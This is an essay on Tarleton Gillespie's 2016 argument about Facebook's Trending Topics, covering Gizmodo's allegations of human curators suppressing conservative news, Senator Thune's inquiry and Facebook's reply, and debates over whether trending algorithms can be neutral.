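# Tarleton Gillespie on Facebook's Trending Topics and its human curators (2016)

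## What Trending Topics was and what Facebook was accused of

Trending Topics was a list of currently popular subjects that Facebook showed beside its news feed from January 2014. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported that contract workers edited the list and that some kept conservative news off it. Tarleton Gillespie, a scholar of communication, responded that month with two essays, arguing that every list of this kind needs human judgment and that Facebook had badly organised the people who provided it.

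Gillespie was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research New England and held an affiliated post at Cornell University. He had written for the magazine Salon about misplaced faith in Twitter's trending list, and his chapter *#Trendingistrending* (2016) dealt with the spread of such lists. He posted the first essay, *Facebook Trending* (2016), on 9 May 2016 on the blog of the Social Media Collective, a group of researchers at Microsoft, and on Culture Digitally, a scholarly blog he helped run. The second appeared on the Social Media Collective blog on 18 May. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, republished it the next day as *Algorithms, clickworkers, and the befuddled fury around Facebook Trends* (2016).

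### How a topic reached the list

Software first assembled a queue of candidate topics, many of them only a word or a hashtag. According to Facebook vice-president Justin Osofsky in *Information About Trending Topics* (2016), the trending algorithm looked for subjects that people on Facebook were mentioning often and whose mentions had risen sharply over a short time. A crawler that read the feeds of outside news sites added breaking stories so that they could reach the Trending list sooner.

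Curators, whom Facebook preferred to call reviewers, then worked through the queue. There were between a dozen and twenty of them, mostly young journalists employed on contract by outside firms. According to Gizmodo's 3 May article, *Want to Know What Facebook Really Thinks of Journalists?*, a curator read the algorithm's candidates from most to least popular and worked out which news story each one referred to. The hashtag "#lunch" surges every midday but refers to no event, so a curator would throw it out. If a topic did match a story, the curator approved it, wrote a headline and a three-sentence summary, attached an image or a Facebook video, and chose the article that the topic would link to.

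Curators also gave each topic a category, such as sports or science, and could raise its "importance level", which made users more likely to see it, if it was leading the coverage at enough of ten major news outlets. Quartz's *Leaked documents show Facebook's trending stories are often hand-picked by humans* lists four levels, from "Normal" to "Nuclear", which Facebook reserved for stories so big that they come only one to three times a year. A final algorithm then personalized the list based on the user's location, the Pages they had liked and what was trending across the site, so two people could see different topics at the same time.

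Facebook used the word "blacklist" for removing a proposed topic. Curators usually did this because the topic duplicated another or did not correspond to a real event. Osofsky said curators rejected about 40% of the topics in the queue, most of them what he called noise, such as "braised", "DVD" and "#weekend". Rejection was usually temporary. After a day or less, a topic that was still surging came back to be reviewed again.

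Users knew almost none of this. Facebook's explanation to them, which Gillespie quotes in his second essay, mentions topics that have "recently spiked in popularity" and some personalisation, but not the curators.

### Gizmodo's two articles

Five former curators spoke to Gizmodo for the 3 May article, all anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Most of what they described concerned their working conditions, but they also talked about their discretion. One said that there was "no real standard" for what counted as news and that the curator decided. Curators blacklisted topics every day, often because fewer than three traditional news sources had covered the story, but the rules were otherwise so loose that a curator could drop a topic without much of a reason. When Gizmodo asked whether this power had been abused, the curators it interviewed said they had seen no sign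 of it.

That answer is hard to reconcile with what Gizmodo published six days later, on 9 May. The article opened, in the passage that Snopes reproduced, with the charge that Facebook workers "routinely suppressed" news of interest to conservative readers. It attributed the charge to one former curator, a journalist who was again anonymous and was one of very few conservatives on the team. The curator described starting a shift to find popular conservative topics missing from the list, and had kept a running log of the omissions, which Gizmodo obtained. The log included Lois Lerner, a tax official whom Republicans accused of singling out conservative groups; Scott Walker, the governor of Wisconsin; the Drudge Report, a conservative news aggregator; Chris Kyle, a former Navy sniper killed in 2013; and the commentator Steven Crowder.

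A second former curator agreed that there was bias and said that the result depended on who was working and when. This curator complained chiefly that when a conservative outlet had a story, the team had to find the same story at a more neutral outlet. Other former curators told Gizmodo that they had never knowingly suppressed conservative news. Gizmodo said that it could not determine whether left-wing topics had been suppressed in the same way, and that it had no evidence that Facebook's management had ordered or known of any political bias.

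The evidence was much weaker than the word "routinely" suggests. The log was written at the time, which gives it some value, but it listed only missing conservative topics, and the person who compiled it was looking for them. It had no matching list of liberal topics and no count of the conservative ones that got through. The curator said colleagues sometimes seemed to dislike a politician and sometimes had not recognised the topic as news. Gillespie took up this difference in an addendum to his first essay, pointing out that "targeting" conservative stories is a stronger charge than failing to select them or to see that they were stories.

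The same article made another accusation, which drew less attention in Washington but had broader support. Unlike the claims about conservative news, it concerned instructions from managers. Several former curators said managers had told them to inject stories into the list that too few people on Facebook were discussing, or that were not trending at all, and to keep news about Facebook itself off the list.

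### The dispute over injection

On 10 May, Owen (2016) reported for Nieman Lab that Facebook had denied the accusations. Tom Stocky, the executive in charge of Trending Topics, had written that the company had found no evidence for the anonymous allegations. He also wrote, "We do not insert stories artificially into trending topics", and added that Facebook did not instruct its reviewers to do so.

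Two days later the Guardian published a leaked 21-page copy of the curators' guidelines, with a section headed "injecting topics". As Quartz quoted it, the section allowed curators to inject a topic in two cases. They could replace one or more topics already in the queue, to consolidate a story or tidy up how it appeared. They could also add a "newsworthy" topic that was missing from the queue but appeared in another piece of software, the "demo tool". A Facebook spokesman told Quartz that the demo tool found stories from conversations on Facebook.

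Facebook first responded that the leaked text appeared to be an older version, and it published its current 28-page guidelines the same day. But Motherboard found that both sets of documents appeared to conflict with what the company had told journalists. Also on 12 May, Osofsky said that injecting meant replacing a poor label with a better one. If the algorithm proposed "Baja" and "Cabo" when people were talking about a hurricane at Cabo San Lucas, a curator might inject "#Odile", the storm's name.

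That definition covers the first of the two cases in the leaked guidelines but not the second, in which curators added a topic because somebody judged it to be news. Stocky's post would have led readers to believe that curators did not add topics at all. His denial could perhaps be defended on a special sense of "artificially", because the demo tool drew on real conversations and the rule did not cover stories that appeared in neither tool. The former curators described something broader than either written rule. The guidelines confirm that curators injected topics and that newsworthiness could justify it, but not that managers ordered them to add stories nobody was discussing.

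The crawler complicated matters further because it fed the queue from news sites, so a story could enter the process because of press coverage, without any curator injecting it. On the evening of 12 May, Gizmodo published *Facebook Admits Its Trending Section Includes Topics Not Actually Trending on Facebook*, based on a company statement. Facebook had a reason to want such topics. According to the Guardian's reporting, relayed by Quartz, it had moved away from a purely algorithmic list in 2014, after critics complained that its users were seeing too little about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri.

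The leak was less damaging to Facebook on political bias. Fisher (2016), in *Facebook Trending Topics are Curated by Editors, Not an Algorithm*, found an editorial hierarchy and a substantial style guide, much as in an ordinary newsroom, but no instruction to promote or suppress any political view. Within days, Facebook had replaced the term "blacklist" with "revisit" and "injection" with "topic correction".

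### Senator Thune's questions and Facebook's reply

On 10 May John Thune, a Republican senator from South Dakota who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and asked for answers by 24 May. The committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations* includes his questions about who was responsible for the list, whether curators had excluded conservative stories or injected ones that were not trending, and how Facebook trained its curators and checked their work. Thune also asked whether the company kept a record of each injection and removal and, if it did, requested a full list since January 2014. Gillespie thought this last request was the most useful part of the letter, because it implied that outsiders should be able to inspect the curators' choices.

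On 12 May Zuckerberg promised a full investigation, which Facebook carried out itself in about two weeks. On 23 May the company's general counsel, Colin Stretch, sent Thune a 12-page letter and published a summary, *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (2016). Facebook had spoken to current curators, their supervisors, a cross-section of former curators and the contractor, and had analysed data on the curators' decisions. Stretch reported "no evidence of systematic political bias" in which stories appeared or how prominently, and said curators had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical" rates.

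Press accounts of the letter differ on how much data this was based on. eWeek's *Facebook to Thune* (2016) reports that the comparison of approval rates used 3,000 curator decisions, and that the only clear pattern was that curators more often boosted topics popular across the political spectrum. The Hill mentions data logs for "over 600 decisions". These may have been separate reviews, one statistical and the other of particular cases, though neither outlet describes them that way.

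Stretch also addressed some of the names in the allegations. Stories about Ted Cruz, Rand Paul, Mitt Romney and Scott Walker had each appeared as trending topics dozens of times, according to VOA's *US Senator*, and Donald Trump and the hashtag "#GOPDebate" were among the topics that curators had accepted most often since early 2015. He conceded that until July 2015, Facebook's guidance to curators might have blocked or delayed topics that major news organisations were not covering. He also conceded that it was "impossible to fully exclude" that some curator had at some point acted from an improper motive, according to Next TV's *Facebook to Adjust 'Trending Topics'*.

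The comparison of approval rates is evidence against the broadest version of the charge. If the curators as a group had rejected conservative topics in large numbers, those topics should have had a noticeably lower approval rate, and Stretch reported that they did not.

Comparing overall approval rates is a much weaker test of what Gizmodo's witnesses described, which was a list that changed with whoever was on shift. Suppose ten curators share the queue equally and approve 55% of political topics, except that one approves conservative topics at half that rate. The team's overall rate for conservative topics would drop only to about 52%. In a sample of 3,000 decisions, split evenly between liberal and conservative topics, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Figures for each curator would have been more informative, but Stretch's summary has none.

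The conservative curator complained of finding topics missing at the start of a shift. A topic that one curator rejected in the evening and another approved the next morning would have been missing overnight but still ended up on the list. So the dozens of appearances by Cruz or Walker do not show that the log was wrong about the particular occasions it recorded.

Equal approval rates are also evidence of equal treatment only if the two groups of topics were equally good candidates. If the conservative topics in the queue were, on average, more clearly tied to real news events, even-handed curators would have approved a higher share of them, and equal rates would be a sign of bias against them. If they were weaker candidates, equal rates would be a sign of bias in their favor.

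Facebook did the analysis itself. It chose which decisions to examine and which topics counted as liberal or conservative, and its summary gives neither the rates nor the rule for sorting topics. The current curators it interviewed knew they could be fired for breaking the guidelines, so they were unlikely to admit doing so. Facebook may not have spoken to the person who kept the log, and may not have known that person's name. The result may still be true, and no outsider could have done the analysis without Facebook's help, because Facebook held the records. But Facebook was reporting on its own conduct after promising its users neutrality, and it was under pressure from a Senate committee.

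Thune was largely satisfied with Facebook's response. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics" Bias Allegations*, he said that Facebook's admission of the limits of its efforts made its findings more credible, and that he wanted transparency, not regulation. He was more critical about the algorithm, saying that Facebook's description of its method was now "far different from and more detailed than" the one it gave before he asked, and that the list had relied on human judgment more than the company had acknowledged.

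## Why Gillespie says no trending algorithm is neutral

Gillespie thought nobody should have been surprised to learn that people helped produce the list. In his 9 May essay for the Social Media Collective blog, he wrote that trending algorithms "cannot work alone", and on 18 May he wrote: "Algorithms are not neutral." He never defined "neutral", but he was arguing against the idea that algorithms run on their own, free of people's bias, subjectivity and political aims, which he called a myth that Facebook had enjoyed and propagated.

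He does not set the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Records of activity (posts, likes, hashtags) contain surges, but they do not come divided into topics.
2. There is usually more than one defensible way to divide them into topics, and more than one defensible way to measure which topics are trending.
3. Nothing in the records settles which way is right, so somebody has to choose, either in the design of the software or case by case.
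4. Therefore people have shaped every list of trending topics.

### What counts as a topic

Suppose software has to measure how much people are talking about Beyoncé. Some people write "Beyonce", "Bey" or "QueenB", some use the hashtag "BeyHive", and some mention only *Lemonade*, the album she had just released. Before counting these posts, the software needs a rule about which ones belong together. A list of nicknames would handle most of them, but it would not settle whether posts about the album count towards the singer or form a separate topic. Gillespie considered this an easy case, because Beyoncé is a star with a distinctive name who had just been in the news. He thought European tax reform would be much harder. Osofsky gave a similar example of curators having to distinguish the LEGO film from the toy.

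The difficulty with the Republican primaries is deciding how finely to divide the coverage into topics. In early May 2016 the topic could have been the contest for the nomination, the Indiana primary, Donald Trump's win in Indiana, or the response to that win from Paul Ryan, the Speaker of the House. The software would group these together or separate them depending on its threshold. Better software does not help, because the software can already produce every one of these groupings but has no basis for choosing among them. Engineers can set a threshold, but Gillespie doubted that a threshold that made sense to readers for this story would also suit the next.

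An engineer can't avoid choosing by training the software on readers' clicks or by picking topics at random. If the software looks for the threshold that gets the most clicks, somebody has chosen clicks as the test of a good topic. Random selection still requires someone to decide what to draw from, as the philosopher Phillips-Brown (2023) explains in *Algorithmic neutrality* with the example of a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If the editor draws among the candidates, a Democrat gets the interview one time in three. Drawing between the parties first raises that to half the time.

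Naming a topic is now the weakest of Gillespie's cases. He complained that computer-written summaries were clumsy and obviously automated, which was true in 2016, but language models now write fluent headlines. The smaller point that a surge of posts can have several accurate names still holds. "Trump wins Indiana" and "Cruz quits race" would both have fitted the night of the Indiana primary, but they draw attention to different news.

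### The decisions behind a list

In his second Social Media Collective essay, on 18 May, Gillespie made the same case through the number of decisions involved. He listed 24 entries, many of them several questions long, that people must settle to produce something like Trending Topics. He told readers that if their eyes glazed over, that was the point. He sorted the entries by stage, as in this selection.

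| Stage | Some of Gillespie's questions | One of Facebook's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Do private posts count? Is "now" a minute, an hour or a day, and what is the baseline? Is it harder for a topic to trend a second time? Do advertisers get extra weight? | Look for mentions that are numerous and rising sharply |
| Filtering | Who decides what is too obscene or hateful to list? Which topics are too generic? | Drop topics with no current news event behind them |
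| Display | Does a topic get a word, a headline or a summary? Where does a click lead? What falls under "politics"? | Personalise the list by location and Pages liked |
| Repair | What would show that the list had gone wrong? Should anyone step in if every item is about sport, or sounds liberal? Do stories about Facebook belong on it? | Let curators inject some newsworthy topics |

The curators made only some of these decisions. Engineers would make most of the decisions about counting before any curator saw the queue. Users also influence the list, since they produce the activity that the software counts, and some try to game it.

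Gillespie does not rank the 24 entries by importance, though some clearly matter more than others. Whether a topic gets a word or a summary affects how the list looks, while the method of counting affects which topics are on it. Facebook later changed that method. According to its notice *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017), the system would identify groups of articles people were sharing, instead of relying only on mentions of a topic. In the same notice, Facebook told users that an algorithm, not people, selected the topics, although people had just redefined what the algorithm looked for.

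### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the counting decisions can matter. Software compares mentions of three topics, A, B and C, in the past hour with those in a usual hour. People discuss A all the time, while B and C have only just become popular. The posts about C are spread evenly over three hashtags.

| Topic | This hour | Usual hour | Growth ratio | Added mentions | Score on Instagram's formula |
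|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 90,000 | 1.1 | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| B | 6,000 | 500 | 12 | 5,500 | 14,900 |
| C, hashtags merged | 7,500 | 750 | 10 | 6,750 | 17,300 |
| C, each hashtag alone | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 2,250 | 5,800 |

If "trending" means most discussed, A leads by a wide margin. If it means growing fastest, B leads, at 12 times its usual level, and A comes last. If it means gaining the most mentions, A leads again, and the order of B and C depends on whether C's hashtags are counted together. Together they have 6,750 added mentions, more than B's 5,500, but each has only 2,250 on its own.

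The last column uses a real formula, which Instagram (2015), a company that Facebook owned, published for its own trending hashtags:

S = P × ln(P / P′)

P is the hashtag's current share of activity, and P′ is the share the software predicts from past activity. Multiplying by P rewards popularity, and the logarithm rewards novelty. If total activity is the same in both hours, counts give the same ranking as shares, so B scores 6,000 × ln 12, or about 14,900. Instagram scored hashtags before grouping similar ones, so B would rank first. C would rank first if the software merged its hashtags before scoring them.

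Instagram's engineers often chose settings for practical reasons. They tried several baselines, including the same hour a week earlier, and settled on the highest level in the past week, partly because it was easy to compute. They assumed that every hashtag had at least three posts an hour, which cut the memory needed for the counters by more than 90%. They also halved a trend's peak score every two hours instead of removing it at once, because people still liked to see photos for a few hours after an event. Each of these choices can change what appears on the list, even though none looks political.

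Facebook's published definition would not determine how to rank A, B and C, because Osofsky did not say how the algorithm weighed volume against growth. B and C show a sharp increase, but A has far more volume without one.

The three topics are deliberately close, however. If a fourth topic, D, had 200,000 mentions instead of its usual 1,000, it would lead on every measure in the table, and an engineer would struggle to justify a formula that kept it off the list. People shape every list, as Gillespie says, but that does not make every possible list equally defensible.

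### What "manipulated" presumes

Gillespie used the argument to criticise the wording of Thune's letter. One of the questions published by the Senate Commerce Committee asked whether curators had "manipulated" the list, for example by "injecting non-trending content". In an addendum to his first essay, Gillespie objected that it was unclear what the unmanipulated Trending Topics even were. The software finds possible topics, and Facebook and its curators make the list from them. Asking whether Facebook revealed the trends or manipulated them treats trending as a natural phenomenon that exists before anyone defines it. The phrase "non-trending" has the same problem, since A in the worked example is trending by volume but barely trending by growth.

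Elsewhere in the letter, as quoted by the television trade site TVNewsCheck, Thune contrasted a "neutral, objective algorithm" with a list that was "subjective and filtered to support or suppress particular viewpoints". In Gillespie's view, no such algorithm exists. This doesn't undermine Thune's complaint, and may even strengthen it. Thune was accusing Facebook of misleading the public if it presented a subjective list as neutral. If no list is neutral, any company that presents one as neutral is misleading people.

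Curators could also manipulate the list in the ordinary sense, by departing from the rules their employer gave them. This would be manipulation even though people wrote those rules, just as a football referee who enforces the offside rule against only one team is cheating even though people invented that rule. Such manipulation is harder to establish when the rules are as loose as the curators' were.

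Gillespie had made much the same argument about Twitter in 2012. *Can an Algorithm be Wrong?* discussed why #occupywallstreet was absent from Twitter's Trends list, even in cities where Occupy Wall Street protests were under way and its use seemed to be surging. Some people accused Twitter of censorship. Gillespie replied that they assumed the list was otherwise an accurate measure of public discussion. He gave seven possible explanations, one of which was censorship. For instance, the hashtag might have been popular but too steady to count as a spike, or pop culture might have crowded it out.

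He also noted that Twitter favored terms that spread across separate clusters of connected users over terms that a single cluster discussed intensely, which could have counted against the protesters. A designer could have done the opposite, and #occupywallstreet would then have ranked higher. Gillespie called Twitter's choice political because it favors one idea of public debate over another.

His chapter "The Relevance of Algorithms" (2014) applied the point to search engines. In a passage that Phillips-Brown quotes, he wrote that accusing an algorithm of bias "implies that there exists an un-biased judgment of relevance available". He concluded that because no such judgment exists, disputes over what algorithms select have no firm basis. In *#Trendingistrending* he returned to trending lists and treated them as part of the history of polls and audience ratings, which also measure the public's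 interests and report them back to the public.

### Whether the argument excuses suppression

Although Gillespie thought no trending list could be unbiased, he did not dismiss complaints of bias at Facebook. In another addendum to his first Social Media Collective essay, he allowed that some curators could have "deliberately tanked conservative topics" while knowing that this broke company policy. He thought the harder problem was the judgments that curators make even when they are consistent and neutral.

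Gillespie did not explain how this fits with his 2014 claim that such disputes have no solid ground. Phillips-Brown, who criticizes that claim directly, offers a way to reconcile the two. In Phillips-Brown's account, a system is neutral only if values outside its aim do not affect its results. A search engine aims to rank pages by relevance, which has several dimensions, such as how much information a page contains and how prominent its subject is. There is often no correct way to weigh these dimensions, so some pairs of pages are incomparable, and an outside value has to decide their order. Phillips-Brown calls this supplementing the aim. An outside value overrides the aim when it puts a less relevant page above one that is more relevant overall. European Union regulators found that Google did this when it favored its own shopping service. Complaints about overriding make sense because designers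 can avoid it, although they cannot avoid supplementing.

For the invented topics, this means somebody has to decide whether B or C goes higher, and no neutral method exists. But if a curator leaves out D, which leads on every measure, because they dislike the politician it concerns, they have overridden the aim of the list. They can't excuse this by saying that every list involves judgment. Even in close cases, people can object to the particular value that settled the order, and they would be right to object if a curator broke every near-tie against conservatives.

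Applying this test to the real list requires knowing what the list was for. According to Gillespie, Facebook wanted it to capture what users were discussing, match the day's news, keep people on the site, keep up with Twitter and keep advertisers happy. A story can serve one of these purposes and harm another, so it will sometimes be unclear whether a curator who dropped it was overriding the list's purpose or following it.

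### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgment

Gillespie's list of decisions includes both thresholds in the code and a curator's judgment about a single topic. Both are human choices, but they are not equally easy to check, and he does not discuss this difference in his essays.

The guidance that Stretch said might have blocked some topics before July 2015 was a fixed rule. According to The Hill, curators could not accept a topic unless a news organisation, a primary source or a verified profile or page had written one of the first 12 posts associated with it. Anyone who reads that rule can see which stories it would hurt. With the old queue and posts, Facebook could in principle have rerun the rule and counted the topics it kept out. Political motives were much harder to check. In its investigation, Facebook even read messages between curators and still could not rule out isolated cases.

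Fixed rules are easier to audit, but only for someone who has both the rule and the data, and outsiders rarely have either. Gillespie pointed out that researchers studying Twitter could not see private tweets or learn what counted as a cluster, so their reconstructions of the Trends algorithm were sophisticated guesswork. He also recognised that Twitter had a reason to keep the formula secret, since publishing it would help spammers and marketers get onto the list. A bad rule also affects every topic it applies to, not only those that come up on one prejudiced curator's shift. Even a consistent rule can be wrong for the next story, which was Gillespie's worry about setting a threshold for the primaries.

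Case-by-case judgment is easier to audit if curators keep records, which is partly why Gillespie welcomed Senator Thune's request for a list of the topics they had removed or injected. TVNewsCheck called the request ridiculous and thought a senator should not investigate editorial decisions. The list would not show why curators removed a topic unless they had also recorded their reasons.

### "Not neutral" and "politically biased"

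When Gillespie says that algorithms are not neutral, he does not mean that they are politically biased. In his Social Media Collective essay of 18 May, he wrote that political bias "doesn't come from the mere presence of people" but from how an employer organises their work. People could make all 24 kinds of decision on his list and still treat conservative and liberal stories alike. So the approval rates Facebook reported to Thune are evidence about political bias, but not about whether human judgment shaped Trending Topics.

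Phillips-Brown uses "local neutrality" to describe a system in which values of one kind, such as political values, play no part. Osofsky claimed something like this when he wrote that the trending algorithm "does not consider perspective or politics". His claim could be true, unlike the claim that an algorithm is free of human judgment.

Even if it were true, the results might still favor one side. Suppose story B is popular with liberals, who use one hashtag for it, and story C is popular with conservatives, who use three. An engineer who scores hashtags before merging them would rank the conservative story lower without thinking about politics. Phillips-Brown argues that people on the losing side of such a choice have some standing to complain, because the designer could just as well have chosen differently. They would have none if their story ranked lower on every reasonable measure. Gillespie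 saw a similar risk in Facebook's preference for reputable news sources, which he said could have "unintentionally partisan implications".

Gillespie was less clear about how anyone would detect such effects. In the addendum to his first essay, he wrote that it is "nearly impossible" to know whether one has produced a biased picture of reality, because there is nothing to compare it to. This claim is too strong. Taken literally, it would leave no way to tell whether one way of organising curators produces less bias than another, yet nine days later he argued that organisation was what mattered. Facebook had no perfect list to compare with its own, but it could have run two defensible formulas on the same data, or given two curators the same queue, and looked at where the results differed. If one method consistently ranked conservative topics lower than the other, that would not prove which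 was fair, but it would show that the choice between them had political consequences.

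## Why Gillespie blamed the organisation of the work and not the curators' politics

Gillespie did not think a trending list must carry the politics of the people who shape it. In his 18 May Social Media Collective essay, he wrote that believing people are "always and irretrievably biased" is as misleading as believing algorithms are neutral. People work in organisations, and whoever runs an organisation can set it up to counteract bias. He gave the example of journalists, who also make opaque and self-interested choices, but he hoped that professional norms and thoughtful oversight kept most of them from bias and error. If Facebook's curators had overlooked conservative topics, he thought this was "only a symptom" of how the company had organised their work.

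### Clickwork

Gillespie called this way of organising work "clickwork". The employer breaks a job into small tasks, gives computers the ones they do well and people the rest, and sets procedures so detailed that the results look alike whoever does the work. For Trending Topics, software found the surges, and curators named and described them. Gillespie wrote that only people could do the curators' part well, but that Facebook did not invite them to do it "in a human way".

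The former curators who spoke to Gizmodo described conditions that fit this definition. Agencies such as BCForward and Pro Unlimited hired them, and the consulting firm Accenture supplied them to Facebook, where they worked in the basement of the New York office. They had limited medical insurance and got paid time off after six months, but one remembered working through the company's happy hours. Managers generally expected 20 posts a day and timed each one. Curators could see one another's speed in shared documents, and those who fell behind might get an email comparing their numbers with a colleague's. Managers also told them not to mention Facebook on their résumés. By early May 2016, Facebook had fired at least eight of a group of about 20 that year. The former curators said it had not replaced any of them.

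The quota alone does not show that curators had to rush, because 20 posts in an eight-hour shift would leave 24 minutes for each headline and three-sentence summary, less the time spent on topics they rejected. It is more revealing that managers tracked how many posts a curator finished and how quickly, since neither is a good measure of whether the curator had chosen the right stories.

Facebook's *In the Story* guidelines set similar targets for the related job of choosing posts from people involved in a story to show on its topic page. The target was one minute for a sports game, two for a self-contained news story and three to five for a top story such as an election. The company measured success by users' engagement and by each curator's "review efficiency rate".

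The section on objectivity and balance in the same guidelines is evidence against Gillespie. In it, Facebook told curators to look for credible voices on all the main sides of a story and roughly match the split between them. If 20% of legislators had voted for a bill and 80% against, one post in favor and two against would be enough. This is editorial guidance about politics, though Facebook had reduced it to a rule that a curator could apply in a few minutes.

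### What the guidelines and supervisors covered

Gillespie found the guidelines for Trending Topics "mind-numbingly banal". Curators had to capitalise the major words in a description, avoid spoilers for scripted shows and include both teams in the name of a sports topic. He compared the work to a secretarial pool's. Helberger and Trilling (2016), in *Facebook is a news editor*, found that the guidelines didn't mention checking for accuracy, encouraging a diversity of media or protecting editorial independence. They were slightly unfair about accuracy, since curators needed at least three news outlets to corroborate each description, though this meant relying on other newsrooms' checks.

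Rules about capital letters are weak evidence that a workplace is not a newsroom, because newspapers have them too. Fisher had read the same guidelines as a sign that Facebook's operation worked much like an ordinary one. The more serious problem was that curators had little guidance on choosing topics. According to The Awl's *If You Trend It, They Will Click*, they had to assume that every pending topic was a real event until they found otherwise. That rule could help them reject "#lunch", but not decide whether a minor political scandal was news. Facebook had standardised the writing much more than the selection, so the summaries could all look alike while the choice of topics changed from shift to shift.

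Gillespie suspected that this arrangement encouraged bias. Curators had little chance to develop experience together, discuss contentious topics or reflect on their own leanings. He thought frustrated, overworked curators who felt no shared purpose with Facebook might "indulge in their own political preferences". This is plausible, but he had no evidence connecting overwork or resentment to the rejection of any particular topic.

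He also overstated the problem in his first Social Media Collective essay, on 9 May, when he wrote that Facebook had provided no ongoing oversight. Two weeks later, Stretch described several forms of oversight in his letter to Senator Thune, which Traffic Marketing News' *Facebook Addresses Trending Topics Flap in Letter to Sen. John Thune* (2016) quotes at length. A Facebook employee attended each curator's initial training, and new curators shadowed experienced ones. Copy editors corrected their work, Accenture's team leads tracked errors, and Facebook staff met the team leads every week to discuss quality and consistency. A narrower version of Gillespie's criticism still holds, because most of this supervision was designed to catch mistakes and keep the writing consistent, which does not rule out slant.

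Facebook had organised similar work differently for Paper, a separate news app. In its *Paper Curation Guidelines*, the company asked curators to read the day's main stories before starting and to leave notes for the next shift, including which stories they had purposely left out. Curators could contact three editors with questions, even at night, and could suggest new sources. They also ranked major stories by importance themselves. Paper also involved some clickwork, since curators had to label stories consistently so that the algorithm could learn from the labels. But the contrast supports Gillespie's view that the organisation of Trending Topics was a choice, because Facebook knew how to give curators more of a newsroom's routines.

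### The comparison with newsrooms

Gillespie accepted that news organisations face much the same choices as Facebook and get some of them wrong. In his 9 May essay, he argued that two forces keep them "more honest than not". The first is an institutional commitment to news. Journalism schools teach why news matters as well as how to report it, employers try to shield journalists from advertisers and senior managers, and public editors and outside critics look for bias. The second is competition, because rival outlets readily point out mistakes. He wrote that Facebook seemed to have thought of none of this.

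Many of the curators came from journalism schools, and some had worked at Bloomberg or the Guardian, so they had presumably learned the profession's norms before they arrived. If individual training were enough, Facebook would already have had what Gillespie wanted, so his argument has to rest on the institution around the journalist. The journalism professor Jay Rosen made this point in a Guardian article that The Baron reposted as *Newsfeed saga unmasks the human face of Facebook*. Rosen said Facebook had editorial power "but no editorial culture or leadership", with no editor-in-chief or ombudsman to answer questions about its choices.

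Conservatives had long accused newsrooms of liberal bias, so a promise to run Trending Topics like a newsroom was unlikely to reassure them. *Facebook wants you to think it's just a platform. It's not* (2016), in the journalism magazine CJR, also made the comparison, calling left-leaning journalists choosing front-page stories "the obvious analogy" to what Gizmodo had reported. It added that news organisations had generally followed accepted standards, while social networks made similar decisions less openly.

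Gillespie partly conceded the objection, writing that he had "no desire to glorify the current news landscape". He claimed only that newsrooms have better means of noticing and correcting slant. But he gave no evidence that these means work well against political slant, and competition between outlets may be a poor one. Rivals have a reason to expose a false story, but an outlet whose readers mostly share one political view can gain by giving them the news they like.

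### Gillespie's remedy

Gillespie did not expect social media companies to accept on their own that they were newsmakers. He thought they needed the two forces that act on journalism, competition and "a structural commitment to the public, imposed if not inherent". He did not explain who should impose the commitment or what it should contain. His clearest suggestion, taken from Thune's letter, was that policymakers or courts should be able to examine curators' choices.

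Imposing even that much raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Benton's *Facebook's Trending Topics Are None of the Senate's Business* argued that the First Amendment bars Congress from restricting the press, so Congress cannot claim oversight of an independent organisation's editorial process. The Reporters Committee's *Letter to Sen. Thune on Facebook inquiry* also raised concerns about the request for information. Thune himself said in his Senate Commerce Committee statement that private companies were "fully entitled to espouse their own views".

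The more convincingly Gillespie shows that Facebook does editorial work, the stronger Facebook's claim to First Amendment protection becomes, which is awkward for him. Helberger and Trilling drew nearly the opposite conclusion from European law, which makes editors fully responsible for what they publish but limits hosts' responsibility for other people's content. They argued that Trending Topics had made Facebook an editor and that media regulators should therefore look more closely at the company.

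Competition was not an obvious solution either. Gillespie thought Facebook had injected news stories partly to beat Twitter, so competition had already pushed it towards news without a newsroom's safeguards. News organisations could expose Facebook's failings, as Gizmodo did, but CJR pointed out that the ones best able to investigate the company increasingly depended on it to survive.

### The rules about news outlets

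Facebook's rules about sources are the best test of Gillespie's claim because they could have produced a political slant whoever the curators were. To decide whether a story deserved extra prominence, curators checked ten news sites. According to Motherboard, these were CNN, NBC, the BBC, Fox News, the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal, the Guardian, USA Today and Yahoo News, which BuzzFeed News replaced in the later guidelines. A story that led at least five sites became a "National Story", and one that led at least seven became a "Major Story". A story that led all ten could become "Nuclear" if an editor approved.

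Of the ten sites, Motherboard considered only Fox News and the Wall Street Journal to be widely seen as conservative. A story that led only those two was three sites short of "National", while a story could become "Major" through the other eight alone. This rule made a story of interest mainly to conservatives less likely to gain prominence, although the other eight were not a liberal bloc and the biggest stories would often lead sites of every kind.

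Other rules affected whether a topic appeared at all. The three outlets that corroborated a description had to come from "Media 1K", a list of more than a thousand outlets. Gizmodo's sources said that they regularly avoided the conservative sites Breitbart and The Blaze, as well as World Star Hip Hop, although nobody had explicitly told them to suppress these outlets. The rule about a topic's first 12 posts applied until July 2015, when, according to The Hill, Facebook changed its guidance to let curators accept topics that major outlets were not covering.

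Rosen suggested that curators might have relied heavily on established outlets even without a strict rule, because they had no authority at Facebook and wanted to avoid embarrassing mistakes. The easiest course was to choose what major news organisations were already publishing. Curators could then leave out a story found only on right-wing sites "for reasons of bureaucracy more than bias". This explanation supports Gillespie's argument better than his own suggestion about frustrated curators, because it connects the organisation of the work to a documented preference for certain sources.

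A hypothetical case shows how this could look like suppression even if no curator had a political motive. A conservative site breaks a story at 9 a.m., and people on Facebook begin discussing it. A curator finds no established outlet covering it and removes the topic, which usually keeps it off the list for 24 hours. At 3 p.m. CNN and two newspapers pick up the story. A conservative curator who starts work at 4 p.m. finds a popular, well-covered story missing from the list, and by the next morning people may have stopped discussing it.

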